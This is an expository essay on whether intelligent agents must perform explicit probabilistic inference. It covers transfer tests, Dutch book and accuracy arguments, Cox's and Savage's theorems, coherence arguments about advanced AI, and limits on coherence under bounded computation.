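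Explicit inference is recognisable when an agent can change its priors, likelihoods or losses separately and recombine them with the same procedure. Storing these parts separately saves memory and experience. For example, ten prevalences, ten tests and ten sets of losses make 1,000 combinations, each with a positive and a negative test result. An agent that stores the parts needs 30 entries and a rule for combining them, while an agent that stores decisions needs 2,000 entries.

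### Why correct answers are weak evidence

While the prevalence stays at 1%, the four machines give the same answers, and those answers are consistent with more than one set of probabilistic beliefs. Imagine a reasoner who believes that the disease affects 5% of women, and that the test is positive for 99% of the ill and 51.6% of the healthy. She thinks the disease is far more common and the test far worse than the formula program assumes, yet she also answers 9.2% after a positive result and 0.1% after a negative one. Her answers differ from the program's only when something changes. If both are told that the prevalence is now 10%, she answers 17.6% after a positive result, while the program answers 52.6%.

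*Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "model indeterminacy" for the problem that a researcher can find assumptions under which any computation counts as probabilistic inference. For example, averaging ten measurements of a car's speed gives the most probable speed if the errors follow a bell curve, so even this simple arithmetic can count as probabilistic inference. Without a further constraint, every system that does anything sensible is "probabilistic", and the word doesn't distinguish between them.

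Many researchers have added the constraint that the agent must perform as well as a reasoner with the correct assumptions. Lippl and colleagues think this excludes too much and also admits too much. It would exclude scientists who analyse data with statistical models they know to be wrong, even though nobody denies that those models are probabilistic. It would also admit the lookup table at the clinic and every sufficiently expressive neural network, since a flexible enough learning algorithm can turn inputs into optimal outputs on almost any task.

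Maloney and Zhang (2010), in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, describe "imperfectly optimal observers", agents that calculate correctly from inaccurate numbers. Such an agent may do worse than one that uses a crude rule and no prior. So an agent's results, good or poor, don't show whether it uses explicit inference.

### Tests of transfer

A better test is to change one part of the problem and observe the agent's first responses. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argued that near-optimal performance is a necessary but weak sign that an agent follows Bayesian decision theory, which combines Bayes' rule with the costs and benefits of actions. They described a process that combines perceptual cues almost optimally but bears little resemblance to that theory. They proposed transfer criteria, which test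 whether an agent can handle a new task in a familiar environment, or a familiar task in a new one, without learning it afresh.

Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, explain how the criteria distinguish two kinds of learner. A learner that stores a separate table for every pairing of prior and cue will eventually weigh the two correctly, but when a less reliable cue appears, it needs practice with feedback before it gives that cue less weight. A learner that stores the prior separately from the cues should adjust on the first trial. Their own volunteers did so only after the experimenters told them that the priors differed in spread, and even then imperfectly. Maloney and Zhang add a test in which researchers estimate an agent's prior about the same thing from two different experiments. If the estimates disagree, the agent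 probably has no single prior that it uses in both.

Lippl and colleagues want a stricter test, because a machine can recombine its parts without treating them as probabilities. Suppose a machine gives each diagnosis one score for how common it is and another for how well it fits the test result, then picks the diagnosis with the higher total. If the scores are logarithms of probabilities, the machine always picks the more probable diagnosis, and it correctly switches from "healthy" to "ill" when the prevalence rises to 10%. But its designer may have thought of it only as a points system, and that description fits its choices equally well.

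They therefore look for calculations that are hard to explain unless the agent weights each possibility by its probability. The main one is marginalisation, which in their broad sense means averaging over the possibilities. Suppose people learn from clear displays of a quantity *x* that its value to them is *x*². The experimenter then blurs the display, so that their belief about *x* becomes a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The average of *x*² over such a curve is the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation, here 9 + 4 = 13. Someone who squared their best estimate would answer 9. If people trained only on clear displays answer 13 straight away, and do comparably well with other functions, each success would have to be a coincidence if they were not using probabilities. A similar test uses change of variables, which converts a distribution over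 one quantity into a distribution over another, such as from a car's speed to its stopping time.

The stricter test affects how researchers interpret existing results. Kiryakova and colleagues accept an experiment by Sato and Kording as evidence that people represent probabilities, because the participants combined a new prior with a cue they had met only alongside an old one. Lippl and colleagues don't accept it, because the best answer in that task was the most probable value, which a system that adds scores could also find. The scoring machine at the clinic shows that their worry is reasonable. It picks "ill" whether the chance of illness is 52.6% or 99%, so it can't decide about a biopsy when the consequences of each choice change. That decision requires averaging over both possibilities, and an agent that still decides correctly after such a change has used its numbers as probabilities.

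These tests concern what an agent does with uncertainty, and they don't establish whether a given state inside the agent represents uncertainty. An X-ray may be hard to read because the patient moved or because her tissue is dense. If activity in some part of a machine rises whenever patients move, it might represent doubt about the diagnosis or just movement. Lippl and colleagues propose using source invariance to distinguish the two. The state should be the same for a moving patient and for dense tissue whenever they make the diagnosis equally doubtful, so that an observer can't tell from the state which was responsible. It should also be specific, so that doubt about the diagnosis is distinguishable from doubt about the patient's age. A machine with such a state has less to learn, because for each new task it only has to learn how to respond to levels of doubt, rather than to every mixture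 of movement and density.

Lippl and colleagues stress that source invariance and probabilistic transfer both come in degrees. A state may be the same for two sources of doubt but different for a third, and an agent may average correctly over some functions but badly over others.

### What makes information explicit

Philosophers have tied explicitness to several properties, which the four machines have to different degrees. David Kirsh argued in 1990 that information is explicit to the extent that a system can use it immediately, whatever form it takes. By this standard, the lookup table contains the posterior more explicitly than the formula program does, because the table can retrieve 9.2% while the program has to calculate it. The program, however, contains the prior more explicitly. Explicit inference thus requires its inputs, such as the prior, to be ready for use, and an agent can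 have explicit posteriors without performing explicit inference.

Neuroscientists use a similar idea when they decide where the brain represents something. The retina's activity contains all the information that later visual areas use to recognise a face or a chair, but a decoder would have to be about as complicated as those areas to extract the category from it. A much simpler decoder is enough in the inferotemporal cortex. Lippl and colleagues cite this contrast and suggest treating uncertainty the same way, by comparing how easily a simple decoder can extract the level of uncertainty with how easily it can extract the sources of that uncertainty.

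In 1983 Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit information. Information is explicit if the system contains a structure that stands for it and a mechanism for reading that structure. It is implicit if it follows logically from what is explicit, as the answer for a prevalence of 10% follows from the formula program's contents even before anyone asks for it. It is tacit if it is built into the system as know-how. Dennett pointed out that some know-how must always be tacit, since a stored rule does nothing without a mechanism that applies it. Bayes' rule can therefore be tacit in an agent that performs explicit inference. The sampler, for example, contains no statement of the rule but follows it because of the order in which it draws, discards and counts.

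In the 1980s, Martin Davies argued that a system tacitly knows a rule only if a single causal mechanism accounts for all the steps that conform to it. Changing the lookup table's entry for positive results doesn't change its entry for negative results, so no common mechanism produces both. One change to the network's bias corrects both answers. By Davies's condition, the network is closer than the table to knowing something general about the disease, even though both gave the same wrong answer after the announcement.

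### Credence as a propensity to sample

The sampler meets the definition of explicit inference, but it stores probabilities only in a loose sense. It represents 1% with an urn from which it draws a red ball once in a hundred draws on average, rather than with a numeral.

Icard, in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, suggests that many human credences are like this. On his account, people have an internal model of the world that generates possible situations, and a person's credence in an event corresponds to how often the model would produce it. Icard contrasts this with older definitions, which identify credences with the bets an agent considers fair, or with whatever numbers make best sense of its choices. Those definitions apply even to agents that represent no probabilities, so in effect they define credence at the level of as-if inference. By a betting definition, the lookup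 table and the formula program have the same credence of 9.2%. Icard wants a notion that explains how a mind produces its judgements. He wants credences to reflect how things look to the agent, respond to evidence, and combine with the agent's desires to guide its actions.

Sampling also helps answer an old objection that minds can't hold probabilities because they would need too many. In one of Icard's examples, listeners hear a description of a room in a house and judge how likely it is to contain a chair or a stove. A mention of a sink may make a stove seem more likely than a chair. With 40 possible features there are over a trillion possible rooms, and no one could store a probability for each. A model that generates imaginary rooms doesn't need to store them. But sampling can be slow when the evidence is rare. The clinic's sampler throws away every simulated patient whose result doesn't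 match the evidence, so for a one-in-a-million finding it would need to simulate about a million patients to get one match.

An agent short of time might stop at the first match. After a positive result, it would answer "ill" 9.2% of the time and "healthy" the rest, and no single answer would reveal its credence. It would be right about 83% of the time, whereas an agent that always answered "healthy" would be right 91% of the time. This sampler still adapts to new prevalences just as readily, because its urns are still separate. But its choices don't match those of a reasoner who acts on the most probable diagnosis, so explicit inference that is cut short need not produce as-if inference.

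### Amortised inference

Amortised inference means learning a direct mapping from evidence to answers in advance, so that answering each question later takes little calculation. Suppose a designer simulates thousands of clinics with prevalences from 0.1% to 20%, and trains a larger network to predict which patients are ill from the test result and the local prevalence. The designer has to specify priors and likelihoods separately to run the simulation, but the trained network need not represent them separately. Given a prevalence of 10% and a positive result, it outputs a 52.6% probability of illness without data from new patients or further simulation.

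This network gives the right answers when the prevalence changes, which the single neuron did not. It would still fail if the clinic switched to a test with different error rates, because its inputs don't include those rates. Its success with prevalences also doesn't show which method it learned. It may convert the prevalence into log odds and add the evidence from the test, which is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form and works at any prevalence. Or it may have fitted a curve that interpolates between its training examples. Trying a prevalence of 60%, where the right answer is 93.8%, would probably distinguish the two.

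The designer's intentions don't settle the matter either. A variational auto-encoder is a network designed to output a probability distribution over hidden features of its input. Lippl and colleagues point out that this distribution may only keep the network from fitting its training data too closely, and that other ways of preventing this can work about as well. Conversely, a network with no probabilistic parts might, through training, develop a state that meets all their criteria.

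Some systems are explicit about a limited range of questions. In a distributed distributional code, one proposal for how neurons represent uncertainty, a population of neurons stores the averages of a fixed set of functions. If a system has stored that *x* averages 3 and *x*² averages 13, it can immediately calculate that 2*x*² − *x* averages 23, although it never learned that function. If a function isn't a weighted sum of *x* and *x*², the system has to use the closest weighted sum instead, so the accuracy of its answer depends on how closely that sum matches the function.

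The agent's situation determines how much of this flexibility is worth having. In *The Algorithmic Mind*, Icard (2014) proposes judging inferential processes as tools, by how well they serve the agent's goals. A table with two entries serves those goals very well in a clinic where the disease stays equally common for decades.

### Which versions of the question survive

The strictest version of the explicit-inference claim is that a general intelligence must store probabilities as numerals and apply a written formula to them. This is too narrow to be worth defending, because the sampler does neither and recombines its parts as well as the formula program does. Lippl and colleagues similarly reject the idea that a probabilistic representation must include the mathematical machinery of probability theory. Little besides people consciously thinking about probability would meet that requirement.

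The weakest as-if claim, that an intelligent agent's observed behavior must match that of some probabilistic reasoner, is almost empty. The as-if claim has content only if a single reasoner, with one prior, must fit the agent's policy across changes in prevalence, evidence and costs.

The explicit-inference claim becomes a question of degree, about how many parts of a problem a generally intelligent agent must be able to change separately and recombine. Behaviour can't settle this question if memory is unlimited. With 1,000 possible values each for the prevalence and the test's two error rates, a table with two billion entries would pass every test of transfer at the clinic just by looking up answers. An agent with limited memory and experience couldn't use such a table, so a defender of the claim has to argue from resource limits. The defender has to show that any agent that generalises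 widely enough must keep something like priors, likelihoods and costs separate. Showing that the world contains too many combinations to learn one at a time isn't enough, because a trained network can also generalise to combinations it has never met.

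## Probabilistic coherence and what the theorems about it prove

*The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* (Davis, 2013) reports that researchers in AI and cognitive science often call probability theory the only rational way to handle uncertainty and cite theorems as proof. The theorems are correct, but they rest on assumptions about the agent. What they establish about intelligence therefore depends on whether an intelligent agent has to satisfy those assumptions.

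### Dutch books

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. A bookmaker sells one ticket that pays £1 if it rains and another that pays £1 if it stays dry. The agent considers 60p a fair price for each, so it buys both for £1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses 20p whatever the weather. An agent with credences of 0.4 and 0.4 would also lose 20p, because it would sell both tickets for 40p each and have to pay out £1.

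Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti built a general argument on cases like this. According to *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), arguments of this type have three premises, and the second is always a theorem. For credences held at a single time, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent with credence *p* in a proposition will buy or sell, for £*p*, a ticket that pays £1 if the proposition is true.
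2. If the agent's credences break the axioms of probability, some set of these trades guarantees it a loss. If they obey the axioms, no set does.
3. It is irrational to have credences that make a guaranteed loss acceptable when other credences would not.
4. Therefore, a rational agent's credences obey the axioms.

The second half of the theorem has a short proof. If the agent's credences are coherent, then each ticket it trades at these prices has an expected profit of zero according to those credences, and so does any collection of tickets. A collection that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected profit, so no such collection exists.

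The first premise is the easiest to doubt, because an agent might notice that the two weather tickets can never pay more than £1 together and refuse to buy the second. Miller (2022) points out in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* that the agent needs a fair price for every bet the bookmaker offers, and that expected utility theory supplies the usual account of what counts as a loss. The argument therefore starts with an agent that already has numerical credences and bets by them, and shows only that those credences should be coherent.

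The argument also covers only the credences an agent holds at one time. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits Ian Hacking with noticing that an agent can revise its credences without conditionalizing and still be safe from any Dutch book based on its new credences, if those are coherent. David Lewis extended the argument to updating by combining bets made before the evidence arrives with bets made after it.

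Before a breast cancer test, for example, an agent correctly assigns a credence of 9.81% to the woman testing positive and 9.2% to her being ill if she does. But it plans to raise its credence in illness to 80% after a positive result, as many of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists would have done. Before the test, a bookmaker who knows the plan buys a ticket from the agent for 9.2p. The ticket pays £1 if the woman is ill, and they cancel the deal if the result is negative. The bookmaker also sells the agent, for 7p, a ticket that pays 71p if the result is positive. If it is, the bookmaker then sells the agent another £1 ticket on illness for 80p.

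| Agent's gain or loss | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| The two tickets on illness | −70.8p | 0 |
| The ticket on a positive result | +64.0p | −7.0p |
| Total | −6.8p | −7.0p |

It makes no difference whether the woman is ill, because whatever the agent owes on one illness ticket it receives on the other.

A sure loss from bets made at different times is weaker evidence of irrationality than a sure loss from bets made at a single moment. Miller describes an example from W. J. Talbott, in which someone knows what she had for breakfast today and expects to be less certain of it in a year. A bookmaker could exploit that, but forgetting breakfasts isn't irrational, and it may be the best thing for an agent with a small memory to do.

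### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Goertzel

In September 2005, Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list about what coherence theorems mean for the design of an intelligent machine. Goertzel's system, Novamente, used its own method for reasoning under uncertainty, PTL. He had tried PTL on Hempel's paradox, a puzzle about whether seeing a white shoe can be evidence that all ravens are black. He first thought that probability theory got the puzzle wrong, but then found that it agreed with PTL.

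Yudkowsky (2005), in *Hempel's Paradox*, objected that Goertzel should have suspected a mistake in his calculation as soon as the answers differed. If Novamente's betting odds broke the probability axioms, anyone could make a Dutch book against it. If it instead used two numbers for each proposition, buying bets below the lower and selling above the higher, it could avoid sure losses as long as every interval contained the price a coherent reasoner would set. But it would still pass up sure gains.

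Suppose an agent will pay at most 40p for a £1 ticket on rain and will sell one for no less than 60p, and has the same limits for a ticket on dry weather. Nobody can trap it into a sure loss with these tickets. But if someone offers it both tickets at 45p each, it refuses both and misses a sure 10p profit. An agent with a single coherent credence for each outcome would buy at least one ticket, because two credences that sum to 1 can't both be below 0.45. The agent with separate buying and selling prices could get the sure profit by pricing the two tickets together, but then it would have to check for such combinations.

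Goertzel's complaint was about efficiency. He granted that a system could direct its attention, form concepts and control its own reasoning in ways consistent with probability theory. But doing so with a reasonable amount of computing seemed to require many structures that the theory doesn't suggest. Yudkowsky replied that Goertzel was treating probability theory as a library of methods, whereas he himself saw it as a "sanity check", like casting out nines, an old trick for catching errors in arithmetic. In his view, a designer who lacks the computing power for the full calculation should use a different algorithm, while remembering what the right answer would have been. The theory shows how much potential gain is lost by computing less.

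Yudkowsky thought a machine could run on any algorithm whose results stay close enough to those of probability theory, so he was not defending the claim that general intelligence requires explicit probabilistic inference. Using the theory as a check requires someone to know the correct answer in at least some cases, but that person can be the designer.

Goertzel soon supplied an example of such a check. He posted a calculation that seemed to make Hempel's paradox disappear, then withdrew it within about a day. *Hempel's paradox redux* (Yudkowsky, 2005) quotes his retraction. Goertzel's wife had noticed that the calculation resembled a familiar problem about two coins, one normal and one with two heads. If someone tosses one of them and it lands heads, the odds are 2 to 1 that it is the double-headed coin. Goertzel later rejected some of the theorems' assumptions, but at this point he objected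 mainly to the way people applied the theory.

### The argument from accuracy

Dutch book arguments defend probabilistic coherence by showing that incoherent credences can lead to a sure loss of money, which is an odd reason to change a belief about the weather. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, notes that these arguments depend on connecting beliefs to preferences, which have no clear bearing on whether the beliefs are good ones. In 1998 James Joyce published an argument that avoids betting by scoring credences on how close they come to the truth.

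One way to score them is by squared error. A true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and the score is the sum of the squared distances between the credences and these values, so lower is better. If it rains, the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 scores

$$(1 - 0.6)^2 + (0 - 0.6)^2 = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52$$

and it gets the same score if the weather stays dry. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.50 in either case. The agent could thus have known in advance, without any weather forecast, that it would be closer to the truth with those. The general argument is:

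1. Credences are better the closer they are to the truth, and squared error (or some similar score) measures this.
2. For every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that scores better however things turn out. No coherent set has such a rival.
3. It is irrational to keep credences when others are certain to be more accurate.
4. Therefore, a rational agent's credences obey the axioms.

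A graph shows why the theorem holds, with credence in rain on one axis and credence in dry weather on the other. The truth is the point (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it stays dry, and the coherent pairs of credences lie on the line segment between these points. Moving from any point off the segment to the nearest point on it brings the agent closer to both ends.

The argument depends on the choice of score. If one adds up the plain distances instead of squaring them first, 0.6 and 0.6 scores 1.0 whatever the weather, and so does 0.5 and 0.5. No pair does better than 1.0 in both cases, so the argument fails. Anyone who uses the argument has to explain why squared error, or something close to it, is the right measure.

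The theorem guarantees that *some* coherent credences beat the incoherent ones, but a particular coherent agent's credences may not be among them. For example, a coherent agent with a credence of 0.1 in rain and 0.9 in dry weather scores 1.62 if it rains, about three times as bad as the incoherent agent's 0.52.

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, points out that Joyce's argument doesn't link an agent's credences to its actions. Easwaran tries to supply that link by starting from the principle that an agent should prefer an option that is better however things turn out.

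### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox asked in 1946 what rules any sensible system for combining degrees of belief would follow. He needed these assumptions:

- The plausibility of a proposition, given some information, is a single real number.
- The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A.
- The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A.
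- Two correct ways of working out the same conclusion give the same number.
- The functions involved are smooth, and there are enough propositions with different plausibilities for the mathematics to apply.

Most of the proof comes from the fourth assumption. Let *F* be the function that gives the plausibility of "A and B". To find the plausibility of "A and B and C", the agent can combine A with B and then add C, or combine B with C first and then add A. The results must agree, so

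$$F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))$$

where *x* is the plausibility of A, *y* that of B given A, and *z* that of C given both. Under the smoothness assumption, every function that satisfies this equation is multiplication on some scale. In other words, one can relabel the agent's numbers so that plausibilities multiply just as probabilities do. A similar argument about "not A" shows that, after a suitable relabelling, the plausibilities of a proposition and its negation sum to 1.

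Cox's theorem assumes that an agent has a single number for how plausible each proposition is and combines these numbers by fixed rules, which is already close to the definition of explicit inference. The numbers don't have to be probabilities. An agent that stores odds of 1 to 99 for a disease satisfies the theorem, because the odds convert to a probability of 0.01. Cox showed which rules such an agent should follow, but his theorem doesn't show whether an intelligent agent needs these numbers. It also can't be an argument against methods that use two numbers for each proposition, because it rules them out by assumption.

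### Savage's representation theorem

Savage's theorem, published in 1954, assumes no numbers in the agent. It begins with preferences between acts, where an act yields some outcome for each way the world could be. Carrying an umbrella, for instance, yields dry clothes if it rains and a wasted effort if it doesn't. Savage's main conditions are these:

- The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences don't go round in circles.
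- If two acts have the same outcome in dry weather, the agent's preference between them depends only on their outcomes in rain.
- How much the agent likes an outcome doesn't depend on the state of the world in which it gets it.
- Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
- The agent isn't indifferent between everything, and it can divide the possible states of the world into events as improbable as it likes.

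If an agent's preferences meet all the conditions, there is exactly one probability function, together with a utility function that is fixed apart from its scale, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

The theorem derives probabilities from an agent's preferences between bets. For example, an agent might be equally happy to bet on any of the 100 sectors of a wheel. If it would rather bet on rain than on 59 of the sectors, but would rather bet on 61 sectors than on rain, with the same prize each time, the theorem assigns it a probability of about 0.6 for rain. The agent couldn't also prefer a bet on dry weather to one on 59 sectors without violating the theorem's conditions.

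The theorem produces credences from choices alone, which makes it look like a much better argument for probability. But people dispute several of its conditions, and it gives only a pair of functions that fit the choices. Any conclusion about the agent's mind, or about which reasoning methods work, needs a further argument.

### Coherence and useful models

Davis accepts the assumptions for the sake of argument and asks how much the theorems help someone build a reasoning system or explain how people think. He thinks they help very little, because the axioms constrain probabilities so weakly. With six pieces of evidence, a conclusion has 64 conditional probabilities, one for each combination of evidence, including none. The axioms allow any combination of values between 0 and 1 for all 64.

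The theorems guarantee only that *some* probabilistic model exists. A probabilistic model of *k* propositions may need as many as 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 numbers, which is 1,023 for ten propositions and over a billion for thirty. Useful models need far fewer, usually because they treat many of the propositions as independent. The theorems don't imply that such a model exists for a given problem.

Davis illustrates this with a job interview that includes an exam of ten questions. Anyone who gets at least five right passes. Employers accept 90% of those who pass and reject 90% of those who fail, and the exceptions have nothing to do with the answers. Four people write programs to predict who gets the job:

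- Alice, who has no interest in probability, predicts an offer for anyone with five or more correct answers, and notes that this is right 90% of the time.
- Bob uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached. His has 1,024 parameters, one for each pattern of right and wrong answers, and he needs about a million past cases to estimate them accurately.
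- Carol adds hidden variables to her network. This cuts the parameters to 84, but she needs more sophisticated methods to train it.
- Doug counts the correct answers and adds that the decision agrees with the exam result with probability 0.9.

Doug's model is probabilistic and compact, but Davis thinks it adds essentially nothing to Alice's rule.

A defender of probability could correctly answer that Bob chose a bad model and that Doug's model shows a good one existed. But this doesn't defend the theorems, which give no reason to prefer either model and didn't help Doug find his. The comparison between Alice and Doug is less one-sided than Davis suggests. A candidate deciding whether to turn down another job needs the 90%, not just a prediction of "offer". Alice can provide it only because she noted it, and that note is a stored probability.

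Davis's other example shows that a reasoner can be coherent and still reason terribly. An experimenter shows people photographs of Catholic priests, all men, and asks how likely it is that every priest is male. A sensible reasoner might start with a credence of 0.1 that all priests are male, 0.1 that none are, and spread the rest evenly over the proportions in between. After eleven photographs, the credence that all 400,000 priests are male reaches 0.6. Another reasoner treats each priest's sex as an independent coin toss. This reasoner learns nothing about the other priests from a photograph, so the credence that all are male stays almost at zero until the experimenter has shown nearly all of them.

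Both models are coherent. The coin-toss model is absurd if the photographs show priests, but right if they show babies born in Brazil last year. Davis argues that using either model in the wrong case would be more irrational, in the ordinary sense, than committing the conjunction fallacy, even though only the fallacy breaks the axioms.

He even shows how someone could be coherent if their credence that all priests are male rose from 0.1 to 0.9 after one photograph, stayed there after two, and fell back to 0.1 after three. This person need only believe that the experimenter would almost certainly show no photographs if some priests were women, and would almost certainly stop at two if all were men.

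Davis sees one practical use for the theorems. If someone has a well-founded probabilistic model that works, they will generally do better by applying the rules of probability to it than by combining its numbers some other way. If another method does better, the model is probably faulty. Yudkowsky gave the theory a similar role, but Davis adds that there must first be a good model to check against.

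### Representation and real credences

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, question whether Savage's theorem shows anything about what an agent believes. They draw an analogy with a cash machine, which one can represent as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic even though there is no teller inside.

In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility and wants to keep Irene Adler safe. A blow to the head gives him the credences and desires of his enemy Moriarty, but leaves his preferences between acts unchanged. He now wants to put her in danger and believes a certain plan would do it, yet he still prefers the plan that protects her. Savage's theorem derives credences from preferences alone, so it still assigns Holmes the credences he had before the blow.

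One could object that people's beliefs and desires can't be so completely disconnected from their choices. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection relies on a psychological assumption that the theorem doesn't contain. The assumption looks especially doubtful for machines, because an engineer could easily build a program that stores one set of probabilities but chooses its actions from a table that doesn't depend on them.

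Even when an agent does use its stored numbers, they don't have to be probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg give the conversion

$$f(p) = \frac{1}{1 - p} - 2$$

which turns credences of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 into −1, 0 and 8. (It turns certainty into infinity.) The converted numbers rank propositions in the same order as the originals but break all the axioms. An agent that stored them, and used a suitably different rule for making decisions, would make exactly the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser. Savage's uniqueness result applies only to representations that use probabilities and expected utility. It doesn't exclude these others.

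Christensen had tried to close the gap with a norm. If an agent has more credence in rain than in dry weather, it ought to prefer a prize it wins if it rains to the same prize if it stays dry. The norm seems right, but an agent whose credences are the converted numbers satisfies it too, because the conversion keeps them in the same order.

The philosopher Lyle Zynda drew a more radical conclusion from such alternatives. He proposed that the different sets of numbers are just different notations for one state of mind, and that only comparisons like "rain is more likely than not" describe anything real. These comparisons must still follow qualitative versions of the axioms, so his view still requires a weaker kind of coherence. Meacham and Weisberg object that comparisons alone leave out how much more confident people are of one thing than another. People are much more confident that 2 + 2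 = 4 than that George W. Bush is an alien, and this helps to explain why they choose instantly between bets on the two.

Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorem adds nothing if we want only the as-if conclusion, because an agent ought to behave like an expected-utility maximiser only if it ought to satisfy Savage's conditions, and the argument already assumes that it should. They are right about justification, but the theorem is still useful for prediction. An observer who knows that an agent meets the conditions can work out its probability and utility functions from some of its choices and use them to forecast the rest.

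### Whether advanced agents must be coherent

Savage's conditions are requirements on a rational agent, and a further argument is needed to show that a highly capable machine will meet them. Arbital's article offered one based on optimisation pressure, and *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines a simplified version. The premises of this version are that an agent that breaks the axioms of expected utility theory is open to a series of trades that guarantee it a loss, and that developers will put enormous effort into making advanced AI competent. The conclusion is that advanced AI will avoid such losses and therefore behave as if it maximised expected utility.

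The axioms here apply to prospects, which already have probabilities attached to their outcomes. There are four:

- *Completeness*: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: adding the same chance of a third prospect to both sides doesn't reverse a preference.
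- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, the agent will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and won't when it is low enough.

Bales notes that he assumes AI systems have credences. The argument starts from this assumption, so even if every step works, it can't support the claim that a capable agent needs probabilities.

Bales doesn't think every step works. The worst anyone can do to an agent that violates continuity is make it pay a penny to avoid a risk, however small the risk is. The agent gets something for its penny, so this isn't a guaranteed loss.

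He also doubts that capable agents will avoid exploitation completely. Many companies survive fierce competition even though their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. In theory, someone could charge the company for each switch around this circle, but they would have to know about the flaw and have the means to exploit it, and fraud is usually easier. Removing every such flaw also takes effort and computing power that developers could use for something more useful.

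His last objection is that the conclusion may be empty. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It ends up with an apple again and threepence poorer, but it has still maximised its utility if it liked bananas best at the first swap, carrots at the second and apples at the third. No predictions follow from an argument that AI will maximise expected utility until someone restricts what the AI might value and believe.

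People often cite theorems as proof that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing something worse by its own standards. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) examines the theorems usually cited and finds that none proves this. Savage's theorem doesn't involve losses. Dutch book theorems do, but they constrain only credences. The complete class theorem, which links undominated policies to expected utility, assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start.

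Thornley thinks a capable agent could do without the completeness axiom. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. If they were simply indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg, so Thornley calls this a preferential gap instead. The standard objection is that such an agent could swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, ending up a dollar poorer. Thornley answers that the agent can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. This policy protects it from every trap of this kind and never makes it act against its preferences.

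Bales suspects that the case for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model an agent's behaviour. This is partly right, because once Thornley's agent has given up the egg and the dollar for the album, it acts as though it ranked the album above the egg alone. An observer who sees only its later choices may think it has complete preferences. But the policy works only if the agent remembers what it turned down, and its choices in the same situation can differ with its history, which a single fixed ranking wouldn't predict.

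Most participants accept a weaker conclusion. AI Impacts holds that coherence arguments suggest some pressure on advanced AI to become more coherent, at least if it is already somewhat goal-directed. Bales similarly expects exploitability to push AI towards approximating an expected-utility maximiser, mainly in situations it meets often or where someone is likely to exploit it.

The requirement to avoid sure losses constrains an agent's choices. If a lookup table and a program that applies Bayes' rule accept the same bets, they lose the same amount, so a designer who wants to avoid sure losses has no reason on that account to replace one with the other.

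## Coherence when computation is limited

No real agent can have fully coherent credences, even one designed only to avoid sure losses. Coherence requires a credence of 1 in everything that is true in every possibility, including every theorem of logic and mathematics. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is necessarily true, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A coherent agent is at least as confident of a conclusion as of any statement that implies it, so it must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the agent's credence must be 0. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly say 10%, which is incoherent either way. A bookmaker who has worked out that the digit isn't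 a 7 can charge this person 10p for a ticket that pays £1 if it is, and the buyer is certain to lose the 10p.

Someone unsure about a digit of π can work it out by thinking, but someone unsure how a hidden coin landed has to look. Bayes' rule describes how to update beliefs after seeing the coin. It doesn't describe how to update them after doing a calculation, because an ideal Bayesian already knows the result of every calculation.

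Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, point out that an agent with coherent credences about all the statements of arithmetic would know the output of every program that eventually stops. No algorithm can calculate such credences, so a faster computer wouldn't help. This result applies only to agents with credences in a language rich enough to describe computations. In the clinic example, which has four combinations of health and test result, an agent can be coherent with very little computation.

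### Why inference in large networks is hard

Most practical problems are bigger than the clinic's and much smaller than arithmetic. For these, the usual tool is a Bayesian network, which stores the probability of each variable given its "parents", the variables that directly influence it. The probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of these numbers:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

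Storing the network takes little memory if each variable has few parents. Inference means computing the probabilities of some variables given the observed values of others. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Computer scientists widely believe, though nobody has proved, that no algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

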